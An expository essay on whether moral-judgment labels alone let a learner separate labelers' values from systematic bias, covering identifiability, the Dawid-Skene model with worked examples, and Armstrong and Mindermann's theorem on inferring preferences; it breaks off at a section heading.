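# Whether a Learner Can Correct Systematic Bias Using Moral Verdicts Alone

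## What it means to separate values from errors in moral verdicts

Researchers who study moral judgment, and engineers who train AI systems to imitate it, collect verdicts. To give a verdict, a labeler, who may be a person or an AI model, reads a short description of what someone did and marks it "wrong" or "not wrong." Each verdict reflects both the labeler's values and the labeler's mistakes, which may come from careless reading, a false belief about the facts, or a habit of thought that the labeler would disown on noticing it. The problem is whether a learner (any statistical method or AI system that draws conclusions from data) can tell the values from the mistakes using the verdicts alone.

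Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, built a dataset of this kind from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. They took replies to posts from the second half of 2024, kept those that clearly sided with or against the poster, and recoded them as "acceptable" or "unacceptable." After filtering, they had 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, an average of 32 per dilemma. Earlier work on the forum typically reduced each dilemma to the winning answer, but Russo and colleagues kept the full split. If 60% of the people who judged an act called it unacceptable, the share whose values condemn the act may still differ from 60%.

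Discarding the cases on which people disagree does not separate values from errors. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, did this for ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples. For the short everyday scenarios, paid workers wrote one story in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers then relabeled the examples, and the researchers threw out those with low agreement. This removes ambiguous stories and careless labels. But when nearly everyone makes the same mistake about an example, agreement is high and the example stays in the dataset with the wrong label.

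### Noise and systematic bias

Noise is error that varies at random from one verdict to the next, while systematic bias is error that pushes verdicts on some kind of case in one direction. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the same distinction in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, defining bias as the average error in a set of judgments and noise as how much the errors vary. His coauthor Olivier Sibony gave the example of people estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take. Almost everyone guesses too low, which is bias, and the guesses vary from person to person, which is noise.

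Averaging reduces random error but not a bias that all the guesses share. Suppose the renovation will really take 12 weeks, and guesses center on 8 weeks with a spread (standard deviation) of 3. The average of *n* independent guesses has a spread of 3 divided by the square root of *n*. With 9 guessers, the average typically lands within about a week of 8. With 900, it typically lands within about a tenth of a week of 8, which makes the wrong answer look more precise. Adding guessers doesn't move the average toward 12, because every guess contains the same 4-week shortfall.

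Language models have the same problem when they label data. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives an example of systematic error in which a model consistently scores texts higher than human annotators do. Averaging a thousand runs of that model would not remove the gap.

Random errors in yes-or-no verdicts may not cancel out. Suppose that 70% of labelers would call an act wrong, and that each labeler has a 10% chance of ticking the wrong box by accident. The recorded rate is then 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.66, because more "wrong" verdicts are flipped than "not wrong" verdicts. Adding labelers would not bring the rate back to 70%. Here, any error that remains after averaging counts as bias, even if it comes from carelessness.

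The difficult case is shared bias, where most or all labelers have the same systematic bias. Comparing labelers can show that one is unusually harsh, but not that they are all too harsh about the same thing. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that, in data labeling generally, annotators can agree while applying the same flawed assumptions, so agreement is evidence that a measurement is repeatable but does not establish that it is correct.

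### Two meanings of "error"

To call a verdict mistaken is to compare it with something, and there are two candidates for what that is.

An error in a moral verdict can be a departure from either moral truth or the labeler's own considered view. On the first meaning, there is a fact about whether the act was wrong, and a verdict is an error if it does not match that fact. On the second, a verdict is an error if the labeler would withdraw it after learning the relevant facts and having time to reflect. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that taking a penny lying in the street is usually acceptable, while taking cash from a wallet lying in the street is not. A labeler who skims the second story, misses the word "wallet," and marks it "not wrong" has made an error in the second sense, because she would change her answer on rereading.

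Whether a moral verdict is true is a separate question from whether the labeler would endorse it on reflection. A committed defender of slavery, fully informed and after long reflection, might still mark slaveholding "not wrong." If there are moral truths, that verdict is almost certainly false, even though the labeler endorses it. Another labeler might give the true verdict by ticking a box at random, then withdraw it on reflection.

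The statistics of labeling has a close parallel. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) models a label as a true value plus error, in two versions. In the first, each item has one true value for everybody. In the second, each annotator has their own true value, made up of a common part and a stable personal departure from it. The paper tries both versions on a non-moral task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 500 items and four annotators per item. For the first version, it uses the consensus label as the true value and counts any departure from it as an error. For the second, annotators returned two months later and reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. A label counted as an error if the annotator who had given it now rejected it.

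Both stand-ins are reasonable for that task, but both would miss a moral bias that annotators share. The consensus would contain the bias, and the second look would catch only the errors annotators can see for themselves, which are probably fewer than full information and reflection would reveal. Harvey and colleagues also note that annotators would be unnecessary if the truth were available for every item.

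The formal problem is the same under either meaning of "error." The recorded verdict combines a correct verdict and an error, neither of which anyone observes. In the shared-truth model of Chew and colleagues, an annotator's tendency to label an item correctly depends on a sum of terms. Two of those terms, the item's true value and the error that the item provokes in everyone, vary only with the item. The labels therefore provide information only about these two terms added together, and separating them requires something beyond the labels.

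### Identifiability

Statisticians call the missing property identifiability. A quantity is identifiable when the distribution of the data fixes it uniquely. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how economists use the idea, Lewbel (2018) describes it roughly as whether we would know the quantity if we knew the entire population that the data come from. We would know it only if different values of the quantity produce different distributions of data.

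Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define identifiability formally. F(y, θ) is the distribution of the data y when the unknown parameters have the value θ. Two values θ₀ and θ₁ are observationally equivalent if F(y, θ₀) = F(y, θ₁) for almost all possible y. A model is identifiable if no two distinct values are observationally equivalent. If two values are equivalent, every dataset is as probable under one as under the other, so a learner that initially assigns one twice the probability of the other will keep that ratio however much data it sees.

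Having too little data is different from having an identification problem. With ten flips, one cannot reliably tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 55% of the time, but with ten thousand flips one can. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term "identification" in 1949 to separate the two problems. He asked what one could infer if one already knew the full distribution of the observations. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, concludes that more data of the same kind does not help with an identification problem, and that the only remedies are stronger assumptions or a different kind of data.

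*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) uses case counts in an epidemic as an illustration. A count depends on how many people caught the disease and on what fraction of infections doctors detected. A thousand recorded cases could mean 2,000 infections with half detected, or 10,000 with a tenth detected. A health ministry that wants to know which cannot find out by counting the recorded cases more carefully.

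### An act, an omission and three explanations

Moral verdicts can have this structure. Suppose a man knows that a glass of juice will make his guest violently ill. In one version, he hands the guest the glass. In the other, the guest reaches for it and he says nothing, though a warning would have stopped the guest from drinking it. In both, he wants the guest to fall ill, and the guest does. Suppose also that 70% of labelers call the act wrong and 40% call the omission wrong, with enough labelers that sampling error is negligible.

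Write the observed rate for case x as

p(x) = v(x) + b(x)

where v(x) is the rate at which labelers would call the case wrong if every verdict followed from their values without error, and b(x) is the shift that bias produces. The data give p = (0.70, 0.40), with the act first and the omission second. At least three accounts of v and b fit these numbers exactly. The last column of the table imagines a simple policy, which is to prohibit whatever the values of more than half the labelers condemn.

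| Explanation | v (act, omission) | b (act, omission) | What the policy prohibits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers are too lenient about omissions | (0.70, 0.70) | (0, −0.30) | Both |
| Labelers make no systematic error | (0.70, 0.40) | (0, 0) | The act only |
| Labelers are too harsh about acts | (0.40, 0.40) | (+0.30, 0) | Neither |

A learner meant to serve the labelers' values would judge the two hosts differently depending on which explanation is right. Under the first, it would judge the silent host as harshly as the one who hands over the glass. Under the second, it would preserve the difference between them. Under the third, it would judge both more leniently, which is surprising given that 70% of people in the data condemned the act.

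The three are only the simplest of many possibilities, since v can be any pair of rates between 0 and 1 as long as b makes up the difference. If "error" means departure from a moral truth, there are fewer candidates, but still more than one. If each case has one correct verdict, error-free labelers would all give it, so v(x) would have to be 1 or 0. The act's 70% is then either 1 − 0.30 or 0 + 0.70.

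Tracking individuals does not separate values from errors either. Suppose the same people judged both stories, and 40% called both wrong, 30% called only the act wrong, and 30% called neither wrong. Those who called only the act wrong may have misjudged the omission, may have misjudged the act, or may really think that harming someone is worse than letting harm happen. All three explanations predict the same pair of answers from each person.

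Psychologists call this pattern omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which cites studies going back to 1990, defines it as the tendency to judge harm from direct action more harshly than equivalent harm from inaction. Calling the pattern a bias rules out the middle row of the table, but the 70% and 40% figures don't justify that. Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and on their view some or all of the 30-point gap could be correct.

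A model trained to predict the verdicts fits all three explanations equally well, because its best forecast is 70% and 40% under each of them. More training data would not change this. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that Delphi, a system that predicts moral judgments, was trained on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments. With enough examples, such a system could forecast verdicts almost perfectly and still give no grounds for choosing among the explanations in the table. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that a forecast can be identifiable when the explanation behind it is not.

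*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem of the same form about choices rather than moral verdicts. A user repeatedly picks among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but misperceives them in a fixed way. An observer sees only the picks. If the user recognizes every success but mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that succeeds 40% of the time will look like one that succeeds 70% of the time (0.40 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70). An unbiased user with the same starting beliefs and the same rule for choosing, whose options really do succeed at the inflated rates, would produce every sequence of picks with the same probability. The picks therefore can't distinguish the two users, however long the observer watches. The proof covers only biases that stay fixed. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether watching alone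 could reveal confirmation bias, which depends on what the user already believes.

### Four positions

People disagree about how much of this problem remains once a learner has many labelers, many cases and some knowledge of how people judge. Some hold that agreement among labelers reveals their errors, as in the Dawid-Skene model of 1979, which estimates hidden true labels and each labeler's error rates together. Others hold that verdicts alone can never separate values from biases, drawing on a theorem about inferring preferences from behavior in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). A third view is that a learner can recover the values with modest assumptions about labelers, such as that a certain feature of a case affects what they believe but not what they value. A fourth is that moral judgment has no independent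 standard to correct it against, so the bias the learner is looking for may not exist.

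## The view that agreement among labelers reveals their errors

The idea that a learner can find errors without knowing any correct answers comes from medicine. Clinicians who examine the same patient often record different things, and there is no answer key to check them against. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates by comparing the observers with one another. In *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980), including Skene, asked ten anaesthetists to judge from case data whether 200 patients were fit for an elective operation. They estimated each patient's "true" fitness by maximum likelihood, which finds the explanation that makes the recorded judgments most probable, and placed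 each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism. An anaesthetist who is too pessimistic about patients resembles a labeler who is too harsh about acts, so the same method might measure both.

The method works because independent mistakes rarely coincide. If two labelers err independently, their verdicts correlate across cases only because both respond to the same correct verdict. The more strongly their verdicts correlate, the more accurate the labelers must be.

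### The Dawid-Skene model

In the Dawid-Skene model, every case has one correct label, which nobody observes. The prior is the share of cases with each correct label. Each labeler has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each verdict for each correct label. The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that among cases with the same correct label, learning that one labeler erred doesn't change the probability that another did.

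Suppose that 20% of the acts in a dataset are wrong, and that three labelers judge all of them with these confusion matrices:

| Labeler | Calls a wrong act "wrong" | Calls an acceptable act "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 95% | 45% |
| Ben | 80% | 20% |
| Cal | 90% | 10% |

Ada is harsh, since she condemns almost half of the acceptable acts. Ben and Cal have no tilt in either direction.

The model gives the probability of every combination of verdicts. For example, Ada and Ben say "wrong" and Cal says "not wrong" with probability

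0.2 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.0152 + 0.0648 = 0.08.

The first term covers wrong acts and the second covers acceptable ones. So 8% of acts receive this combination, and only 19% of those (0.0152 / 0.08) are really wrong. The learner observes only how often each of the eight possible combinations occurs, and it has to infer the table and the 20% from those frequencies.

To do this, the learner needs to know which verdicts came from the same person. A dataset that records only that 70% of people condemned an act doesn't contain enough information.

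Because the model gives each case a single correct label for everyone, it fits best with the idea that a moral truth makes verdicts right or wrong, or that all labelers would agree on reflection. If one labeler's considered values differ from everyone else's, the model will count the difference as a high error rate.

### Estimating the model step by step

If the learner knew the correct labels, it could fill in each confusion matrix by counting. If it knew the confusion matrices and the prior, it could calculate how probable each label is for each case. It knows neither, so Dawid and Skene used the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which alternates between the two calculations:

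1. Start with a guess at the probability that each act is wrong. A common choice is to give an act probability 1 if most labelers condemned it and 0 otherwise.
2. Estimate the confusion matrices and the prior, treating the probabilities as partial counts. To estimate how often Ada condemns wrong acts, add up the probabilities of the acts she condemned and divide by the sum for all acts. The new prior is the average probability. This is the maximization step.
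3. Recalculate each act's probability with Bayes' rule. For each of the two labels, multiply its prior by the probability that each labeler would give the verdict they gave, then divide by the sum of the two results. This is the expectation step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

At the true parameters, an act that Ada and Ben condemned and Cal excused has a 19% probability of being wrong, so in step 2 it counts as 0.19 of a wrong act and 0.81 of an acceptable one.

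Dawid and Skene called the algorithm a "slow but sure" way to reach maximum likelihood estimates. In the example, with unlimited data, a majority of labelers condemns 30.3% of the acts, so the first estimate of the prior is 30.3%. The estimate falls to 28.6% after one more round and 27.6% after another, still above the correct figure of 20%.

No round of expectation-maximization (EM) makes the observed verdicts less probable, but the algorithm can settle on an explanation that is better than its neighbors and still far from the best. The starting point can matter a great deal, as Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) found in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, using classification programs as the labelers. On one dataset with four possible labels, each program labeled a given item with probability one half. The majority vote mislabeled 4.83% of the items, but EM starting from that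 vote mislabeled 66.48%. Starting from better initial estimates, EM mislabeled 4.44%.

There is no general way to avoid this difficulty. A convex objective has no local optima worse than the global one, so any search that keeps improving ends at the best solution. But Shah and Zhou (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, prove that an objective for this problem can't be convex if it meets two mild requirements. The objective must favor higher ability for labelers whose answers match the inferred truth, and it must ignore the answers of anyone who responds at random.

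Better algorithms can reduce these computational problems, but reducing them does not settle whether the best explanation is the only one that fits the data.

### Why three labelers are enough

The simplest case has a short proof, which *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) turned into an algorithm. Suppose each labeler has a single accuracy p, the same for wrong and acceptable acts. Let +1 stand for "wrong" and −1 for "not wrong", in both the correct labels and the verdicts. Let w = 2p − 1, so w is 1 for a perfect labeler, 0 for someone who flips a coin, and −1 for someone who is always mistaken.

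Multiply a labeler's verdict by the correct label. The result is +1 if the labeler is right and −1 if not, so its average is p − (1 − p) = w. Now multiply two labelers' verdicts together. The correct label appears twice in this product if each verdict is written as the correct label times +1 or −1, and it cancels because its square is always 1. If the labelers err independently, the average product is therefore

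m₁₂ = w₁ × w₂.

The learner can calculate m₁₂ without knowing any correct labels, because it is just the share of cases on which the two labelers agree minus the share on which they disagree. A third labeler adds two more equations, m₁₃ = w₁ × w₃ and m₂₃ = w₂ × w₃. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

w₁² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃.

Suppose the accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the values of w are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The first two labelers agree on 74% of cases, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The average products are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A learner given only these three averages can calculate w₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so w₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, the first labeler's accuracy is 0.9, and dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives the other two values of w.

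Two labelers would not be enough to determine their accuracies, because their average product of 0.48 could come from accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, 0.98 and 0.75, or 1 and 0.74. Adding a third labeler who flips a coin would not help, since m₁₃ and m₂₃ are then both zero and the formula reduces to zero divided by zero.

The sign of w₁ is still undetermined. If the accuracies were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and every correct label were reversed, the verdicts would have exactly the same distribution. No amount of data can rule this out, so the learner has to make an assumption about the labelers. Bonald and Combes prove that the accuracies are identifiable if at least three labelers do not just guess and the sum of the w values is positive, which means that labelers beat chance on average. Shah and Zhou list other common assumptions, such as that every labeler does at least as well as chance, or that one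 particular labeler does.

Even when the accuracies are identifiable, estimating them can take a very large amount of data if the labelers are weak. In Bonald and Combes's analysis, the number of cases needed for a given precision grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w. Three labelers with an accuracy of 0.6 have half the w of three with an accuracy of 0.7, so estimating their accuracies equally well takes about sixteen times as many cases. The sign is also hard to determine when the values of w sum to nearly zero.

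### Recovering one labeler's harshness

Ada makes far more mistakes about acceptable acts than about wrong ones, so a single accuracy figure can't describe her. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) shows that the learner can still recover both of her error rates. The learner needs the labelers' average verdicts and the statistics for each pair and each group of three labelers.

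Code "wrong" as 1 and "not wrong" as 0. Let π be the share of acts that are wrong, and let d be a labeler's discernment, the rate at which they condemn wrong acts minus the rate at which they condemn acceptable ones. In the example, d is 0.5 for Ada, 0.6 for Ben and 0.8 for Cal. The covariance of two labelers' verdicts measures how much more often both say "wrong" than they would if their verdicts were unrelated. Under conditional independence it equals

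π(1 − π) × d₁ × d₂.

The covariances are 0.048 for Ada and Ben, 0.064 for Ada and Cal, and 0.0768 for Ben and Cal. Multiplying two, dividing by the third and taking the square root, as before, gives d × √(π(1 − π)) for each labeler: 0.20 for Ada, 0.24 for Ben and 0.32 for Cal. But these figures depend on both discernment and π. The pairs alone are compatible with any value of π from roughly 16% to 40%, and each value implies a different set of confusion matrices.

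The three-way statistic settles the matter. For each case, take each labeler's verdict minus that labeler's average verdict, and multiply the three differences. The average of this product equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π) × d₁ × d₂ × d₃, which here is 0.02304. Dividing by 0.20 × 0.24 × 0.32 cancels the discernments:

(1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)) = 1.5.

The only solution is π = 0.2, so √(π(1 − π)) is 0.4 and Ada's discernment is 0.20 / 0.4 = 0.5. Since she condemns 55% of all acts, she must condemn 95% of the wrong ones and 45% of the acceptable ones.

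This answers part of the problem. Ada's harshness is a systematic bias, and the learner found and measured it in each direction from verdicts alone.

Counting unknowns helps explain why three labelers suffice here too. The model has seven unknowns: two error rates for each labeler, plus π. Three labelers can produce eight combinations of verdicts, and since the frequencies of these combinations must sum to 1, they supply seven independent numbers. Two labelers would supply three numbers for five unknowns.

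### The general theorems and label swapping

The same approach extends to any number of labels. The joint frequencies of three labelers' answers form a three-dimensional table, or tensor. Under conditional independence, this table is a sum of simple tables, one for each correct label. A two-dimensional table can usually be split into such pieces in many ways, but a three-dimensional table can be split in only one way under mild conditions. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, concludes that the Dawid-Skene model is identifiable if at least three labelers judge enough of the same items and their confusion matrices are nonsingular. With two labels, a confusion matrix is nonsingular if the labeler's verdicts depend on the correct label.

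Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, use this result to give EM a good starting point. They divide the labelers into three groups, decompose the table of the groups' average answers, and run EM from the resulting estimates. They prove that one round of EM then comes close to the best error rate any method could achieve. Their proof assumes that every label occurs, that each group's average confusion matrix is nonsingular, and that labelers in each group are on average more likely to give the correct label than any particular wrong one, though some individuals may do worse than chance.

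Three-way frequencies take a lot of data to estimate, because the same three people must judge many of the same cases. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues instead combine the frequencies for many pairs of labelers, but their method requires two separate groups of labelers, each with a near-specialist for every label, meaning someone who rarely gives that label to an item that should have a different one. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Ibrahim and Fu, 2021) requires only one set of specialists among all the labelers, as long as the learner can fill in the frequencies for pairs who never judged the same items.

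Because yes-or-no moral verdicts allow only two labels, the pairwise condition holds exactly only if some labeler never condemns an acceptable act and some labeler never excuses a wrong one. Every labeler in the example makes both kinds of error, so the pairs left π anywhere between 16% and 40%.

All of these theorems recover the confusion matrices only up to label swapping, so the learner can sort cases into groups but can't tell which group is "wrong" and which is "not wrong". In the example, the learner could equally conclude that 80% of the acts are wrong, and that Ada condemns 45% of the wrong acts and 95% of the acceptable ones, with Ben's and Cal's rates swapped in the same way. This is the sign problem again. With five labels, there would be 120 ways to assign the names instead of two.

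Researchers choose among the possible solutions by assuming that labelers tend to be right. Zhang and colleagues give each recovered group the name that its labelers use most often for it. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2016) uses a model with two labels and keeps whichever of the two mirror-image solutions gives the labelers an average accuracy above one half.

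### The advantage over majority vote

A majority vote gives every labeler the same weight and treats "wrong" and "not wrong" verdicts as equally informative. The Dawid-Skene model lets the weight vary by labeler and by verdict. Ada condemns 95% of wrong acts and 45% of acts that are not wrong, so when she condemns an act, the odds that it is wrong only about double (0.95 / 0.45). When she excuses one, the odds fall by a factor of 11 (0.55 / 0.05), because someone so harsh rarely excuses a wrong act.

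In the example, choosing the more probable label under the model nearly halves the errors, from 11.6% of acts under the majority verdict to 6.5%. The majority verdict is worse than Cal's alone, which is incorrect for 10%, because Ada's harshness often adds the second vote for a mistaken condemnation. The majority also condemns 30% of the acts when only 20% are wrong, while the model's labels condemn 21%.

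If each labeler has a single accuracy p and the two labels are equally common, the best rule is a vote that weights each labeler by ln(p / (1 − p)), as Bonald and Combes show. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so the two weaker labelers together can just outvote the strongest. If the strongest labeler's accuracy were 0.95, their weight would be 2.94, enough to outvote the other two. A labeler who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the learner can still use their verdicts by reversing them.

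Gao and Zhou show how much more accurate the Dawid-Skene estimator can be than a majority vote in a big crowd. Suppose 10,000 people label each item, and 100 of them are always right while the rest guess. The guesses vary enough that the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, or about 42% if there are only 20 experts. The Dawid-Skene estimator can find the experts because they agree with one another far more often than guessers do. Given enough items, its error rate falls exponentially as the number of experts grows.

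The advantage also appears in real data. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues compared the two methods on five sets of labels from paid online workers. These were non-moral tasks with known answers, which the researchers used only for scoring:

| Dataset | Error of majority vote | Error of Dawid-Skene with EM |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 34.85% | 30.02% |
| Bluebird | 21.29% | 12.03% |
| RTE | 10.31% | 7.25% |
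| Web | 26.93% | 16.02% |
| Dog | 17.91% | 15.86% |

Here EM started from the majority vote and improved on it every time, by between 2 and 11 percentage points.

Majority vote can still outperform the Dawid-Skene estimator when labelers' accuracy depends on the kind of case. Gao and Zhou imagine two kinds of item, one common and one rare. Half of the labelers are right 80% of the time about the common kind and guess about the rare kind, while the other half do the reverse. The Dawid-Skene estimator gives more weight to the labelers who do well on the common items, and it uses the same weights for the rare ones. With probability at least 0.3, it mislabels at least the equivalent of an eighth of the rare items, however many labelers there are. The error rate of majority vote, by contrast, falls exponentially as labelers are added. A moral dataset could easily have this structure, for instance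 if some labelers think carefully about promises and others about physical harm.

### An application to moral data

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, applied a version of the Dawid-Skene model to more than 250,000 annotations of moral content by nearly 700 people. The annotators did not judge whether acts were wrong. They read a text and marked whether it expressed any of five kinds of moral concern from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral thinking: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The texts came from three existing collections:

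| Collection | Texts | Annotators | Annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter posts | 33,686 | 23 trained | 128,454 |
| News excerpts | 54,867 | 654 crowd workers | 73,001 |
| Reddit comments | 17,885 | 6 trained | 61,226 |

Skorski and Landowska built into their model a mild assumption that annotators are right more often than not. For a yes-or-no label, their settings correspond to an expected accuracy of 80% before any data are included. This assumption also settles the label-swapping problem. They then added a language model as one more annotator, fitted everything together, and compared its estimated confusion matrix with those of the humans. They did this separately for Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

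The language models typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. They differed most from humans in how much they missed. On average, humans missed 52.7% of the moral content that the method counted as present, while the models missed 19.4%. Humans had a lower false alarm rate, 10.1% compared with 16.1% for the models. Skorski and Landowska conclude that people systematically underdetect moral content.

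The "ground truth" behind these figures is the hidden label that the statistical model inferred from the annotators, including the language model under test. Annotators can miss more than half of what their own annotations establish because the statistical model doesn't take the majority's answer as correct. Suppose that a fifth of texts express concern about fairness, and that five people with the average human error rates read one text. If two of them mark the concern and three do not, the probability that it is present is about 52%. Two marks can outweigh three blanks because two independent false alarms on one text are rare.

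Here the method does what its supporters hope for and finds a bias that majority vote would have built into the answer. Whether the bias is real depends on whether labelers' false alarms are independent. If some texts without moral content sound moral to many readers, the model will count them as moral content that the other readers missed.

The news excerpts also have less overlap between annotators than is ideal for applying the identifiability theorems. They average 1.3 human annotations each, so if every excerpt has at least one, no more than about one in six can have three. The estimates therefore depend more on the initial belief about accuracy and on patterns combined from different people reading different texts.

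Skorski and Landowska did look for evidence outside the annotations. They selected posts in which a language model had found much more moral content than the human annotators had, and an independent expert agreed with the model in most cases. This supports the conclusion that people miss some moral content. But the expert reviewed only posts chosen for that disagreement, so the result doesn't confirm the 52.7% figure.

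### The two assumptions that carry the weight

Conditional independence allows the learner to treat agreement as evidence of accuracy. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues call this assumption debatable but say the model has proved very useful in practice. The assumption is also partly testable. With four labelers, the learner can calculate w₁ in more than one way, and the answers should match. If a fourth labeler with an accuracy of 0.75 joins the three whose accuracies were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the calculation using the second and fourth labelers gives w₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, the same as before. If the first and fourth labelers tended to make the same mistakes, their average product might be 0.50 instead of 0.40. The calculation would then give 0.80, and the mismatch would show that something was wrong with the model. The test can't detect a bias that all four share in full, because that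 bias would become part of the hidden label the learner infers.

The second assumption, that labelers do better than chance on average, is easy to check for images of birds, because anyone who doubts it can look up a few answers. For moral verdicts, its plausibility depends on what counts as an error. If an error is a verdict that the labeler would withdraw on reflection, the assumption means that people would stand by most of their verdicts, which few would deny. If an error is a departure from moral truth, the assumption means that ordinary moral judgment matches that truth more often than chance would. Many people believe this, but the verdicts can't support it, because they would be the same if it were false.

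## The view that verdicts alone can never separate values from biases

The Dawid-Skene model recovers each labeler's error rates only if the learner assumes that labelers do better than chance on average. Some researchers think every method needs an assumption of this kind, even when the learner has every verdict that a single labeler would ever give. They rely on a theorem that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann circulated in 2017 and published at the NeurIPS conference in 2018. The theorem applies to behavior in general, which includes giving verdicts.

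### Why perfect prediction is not enough

In his 2015 Arbital essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what one person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner had to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this problem "easy" because real learners have much less to work with, but he still considered it wide open.

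The table of the person's behavior includes their mistakes, so a learner that reproduces it perfectly will repeat them. To do better, the learner needs a model of those mistakes to identify which parts of the behavior to drop. Christiano therefore thought that this model was the main part of the problem.

The usual methods of machine learning can't supply a model of people's mistakes, because they select whichever model predicts best, and models that disagree about what counts as a mistake can predict equally well. Researchers often assume a simple model in which people choose at random but favor better actions. Christiano accepted that this can work for a narrow task like driving across town, where people are close to rational, but doubted that it would work for designing a city or setting policy.

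*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) gives an example of prediction without a model of mistakes. Language models copy human biases even when a text describes the behavior as biased. Psychology papers that document a bias may therefore make the models more biased.

### Planners, reward functions and compatible pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann formalized the problem with four definitions. A policy π gives the action a person takes in every situation. A reward function R represents the person's values by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning a person with those values and that planner would behave exactly as observed.

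The learner knows the person's whole policy and how the environment works. It can already predict everything the person will do, so more observation can't help it.

This applies to moral verdicts if each case is a situation and the verdicts "wrong" and "not wrong" are the available actions. The reward function gives the higher number to whichever verdict the labeler's values support. One verdict doesn't affect which case comes next, so only the order of the two numbers matters. If there are no ties, a labeler's values amount to a list of correct verdicts, and the planner converts that list into the verdicts the labeler actually gives.

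Suppose Dana judges the two juice cases and calls it wrong to hand over the harmful juice but not wrong to stay silent while the guest takes it. For two cases, there are four possible lists of values and four possible lists of verdicts. A planner assigns one list of verdicts to each list of values, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible planners.

### Any values fit any verdicts

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 has two parts. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. And for any planner p that can produce π, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

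To prove the first part, let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Then p(R) = π for every R. The second part follows from what it means for a planner to be able to produce π.

Dana's case shows that the result doesn't depend on this one strange planner. A planner is compatible with one of the four lists of values if it turns that list into Dana's verdicts, whatever it does with the other three. That leaves 4³ = 64 compatible planners for each list. A learner that began by treating all 1,024 combinations of planner and values as equally likely would be left with 256, split evenly among the four lists, so it would have learned nothing about what Dana values.

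In terms of probability, the learner needs to know how likely the observed behavior is for each candidate set of values:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p).

The last factor is the learner's prior belief about planners, and the sum cannot be computed without it. Suppose the learner considers only two planners for Dana, one that reports her values accurately and one that excuses every omission, and starts with all four lists of values equally likely. If it gives the excusing planner a prior probability of 90%, it will assign a 47% chance (0.9 / 1.9) that her values condemn the silent host. If it gives that planner 10%, it will assign a 9% chance (0.1 / 1.1) from the same two verdicts.

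Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as a case of the gap between "is" and "ought." David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that premises about what is can't establish what ought to be without an extra premise connecting the two. Here the behavior is the "is" and the reward function is the "ought." The match is closest if an error is a departure from moral truth. It is looser if an error is a verdict the labeler would withdraw on reflection, because what Dana would withdraw is a fact about her. But someone still has to decide which conditions count as good reflection, and her verdicts on the two cases don't settle that.

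Armstrong and Mindermann call the connecting premise a normative assumption. It concerns what counts as a value or an error, and observation alone can't establish it. The Dawid-Skene model relies on several such assumptions, including that labelers err independently and are right more often than not.

### How this differs from older ambiguities

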